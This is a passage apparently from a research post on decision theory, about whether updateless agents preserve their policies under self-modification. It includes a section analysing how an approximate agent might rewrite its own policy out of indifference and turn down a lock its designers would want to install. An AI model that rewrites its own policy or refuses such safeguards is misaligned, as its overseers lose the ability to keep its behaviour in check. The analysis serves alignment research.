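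Finnveden agreed that this would defeat the counterexample but thought it was a big assumption. Suppose a person decides how to program an early AI, and a thousand years later its vastly more intelligent descendant makes the corresponding decision with a computer the size of Jupiter. The person's decision probably correlates mostly with the decisions of other people and other evolved species, and the descendant's with those of other superintelligences. Demski accepted that updateless theory may need a more general form, and would count it as a success if the theory fails to tile without the assumption but still picks a reasonable successor.

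Finnveden's objection seems right for agents that change greatly over time and cooperate only because they reason alike. It is weaker against an agent that expects to meet Omega, because Omega predicts the payment itself, and the prediction is the same whether the agent forces the payment on Monday or decides to make it on Tuesday. Finnveden likewise notes that if Alice's and Bob's programs could see each other, installing the updateless one would be much better than installing the one that never pays.

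### Wanting to keep a policy and being able to

An agent that meets the conditions of one of these theorems would not sacrifice anything for a lock against its own later wishes, because it does not expect any of them to conflict with its policy. It could still lose the policy if a fault or an intruder changed its code, because the theorems cover only what the agent would choose.

These results also do not rule out harmful changes that the agent only slightly disfavours. Even if an agent provably never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, it may still do so when it is indifferent. This is harmless if its calculations are exact, but an agent that only approximates them can treat a slightly worse policy as equally good. The example with 44 well-behaved policies shows what can happen as a result.

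A lock that prevented all rewriting would save that agent from losing everything after step 44, but at step 1 the agent values the lock at only 0.097. Because it tolerates choices up to 0.1 worse than the best, it might turn the lock down even if it had to give up nothing in return. If its designers care equally about every step, they would have a much stronger reason to install the lock than the agent has to accept it.
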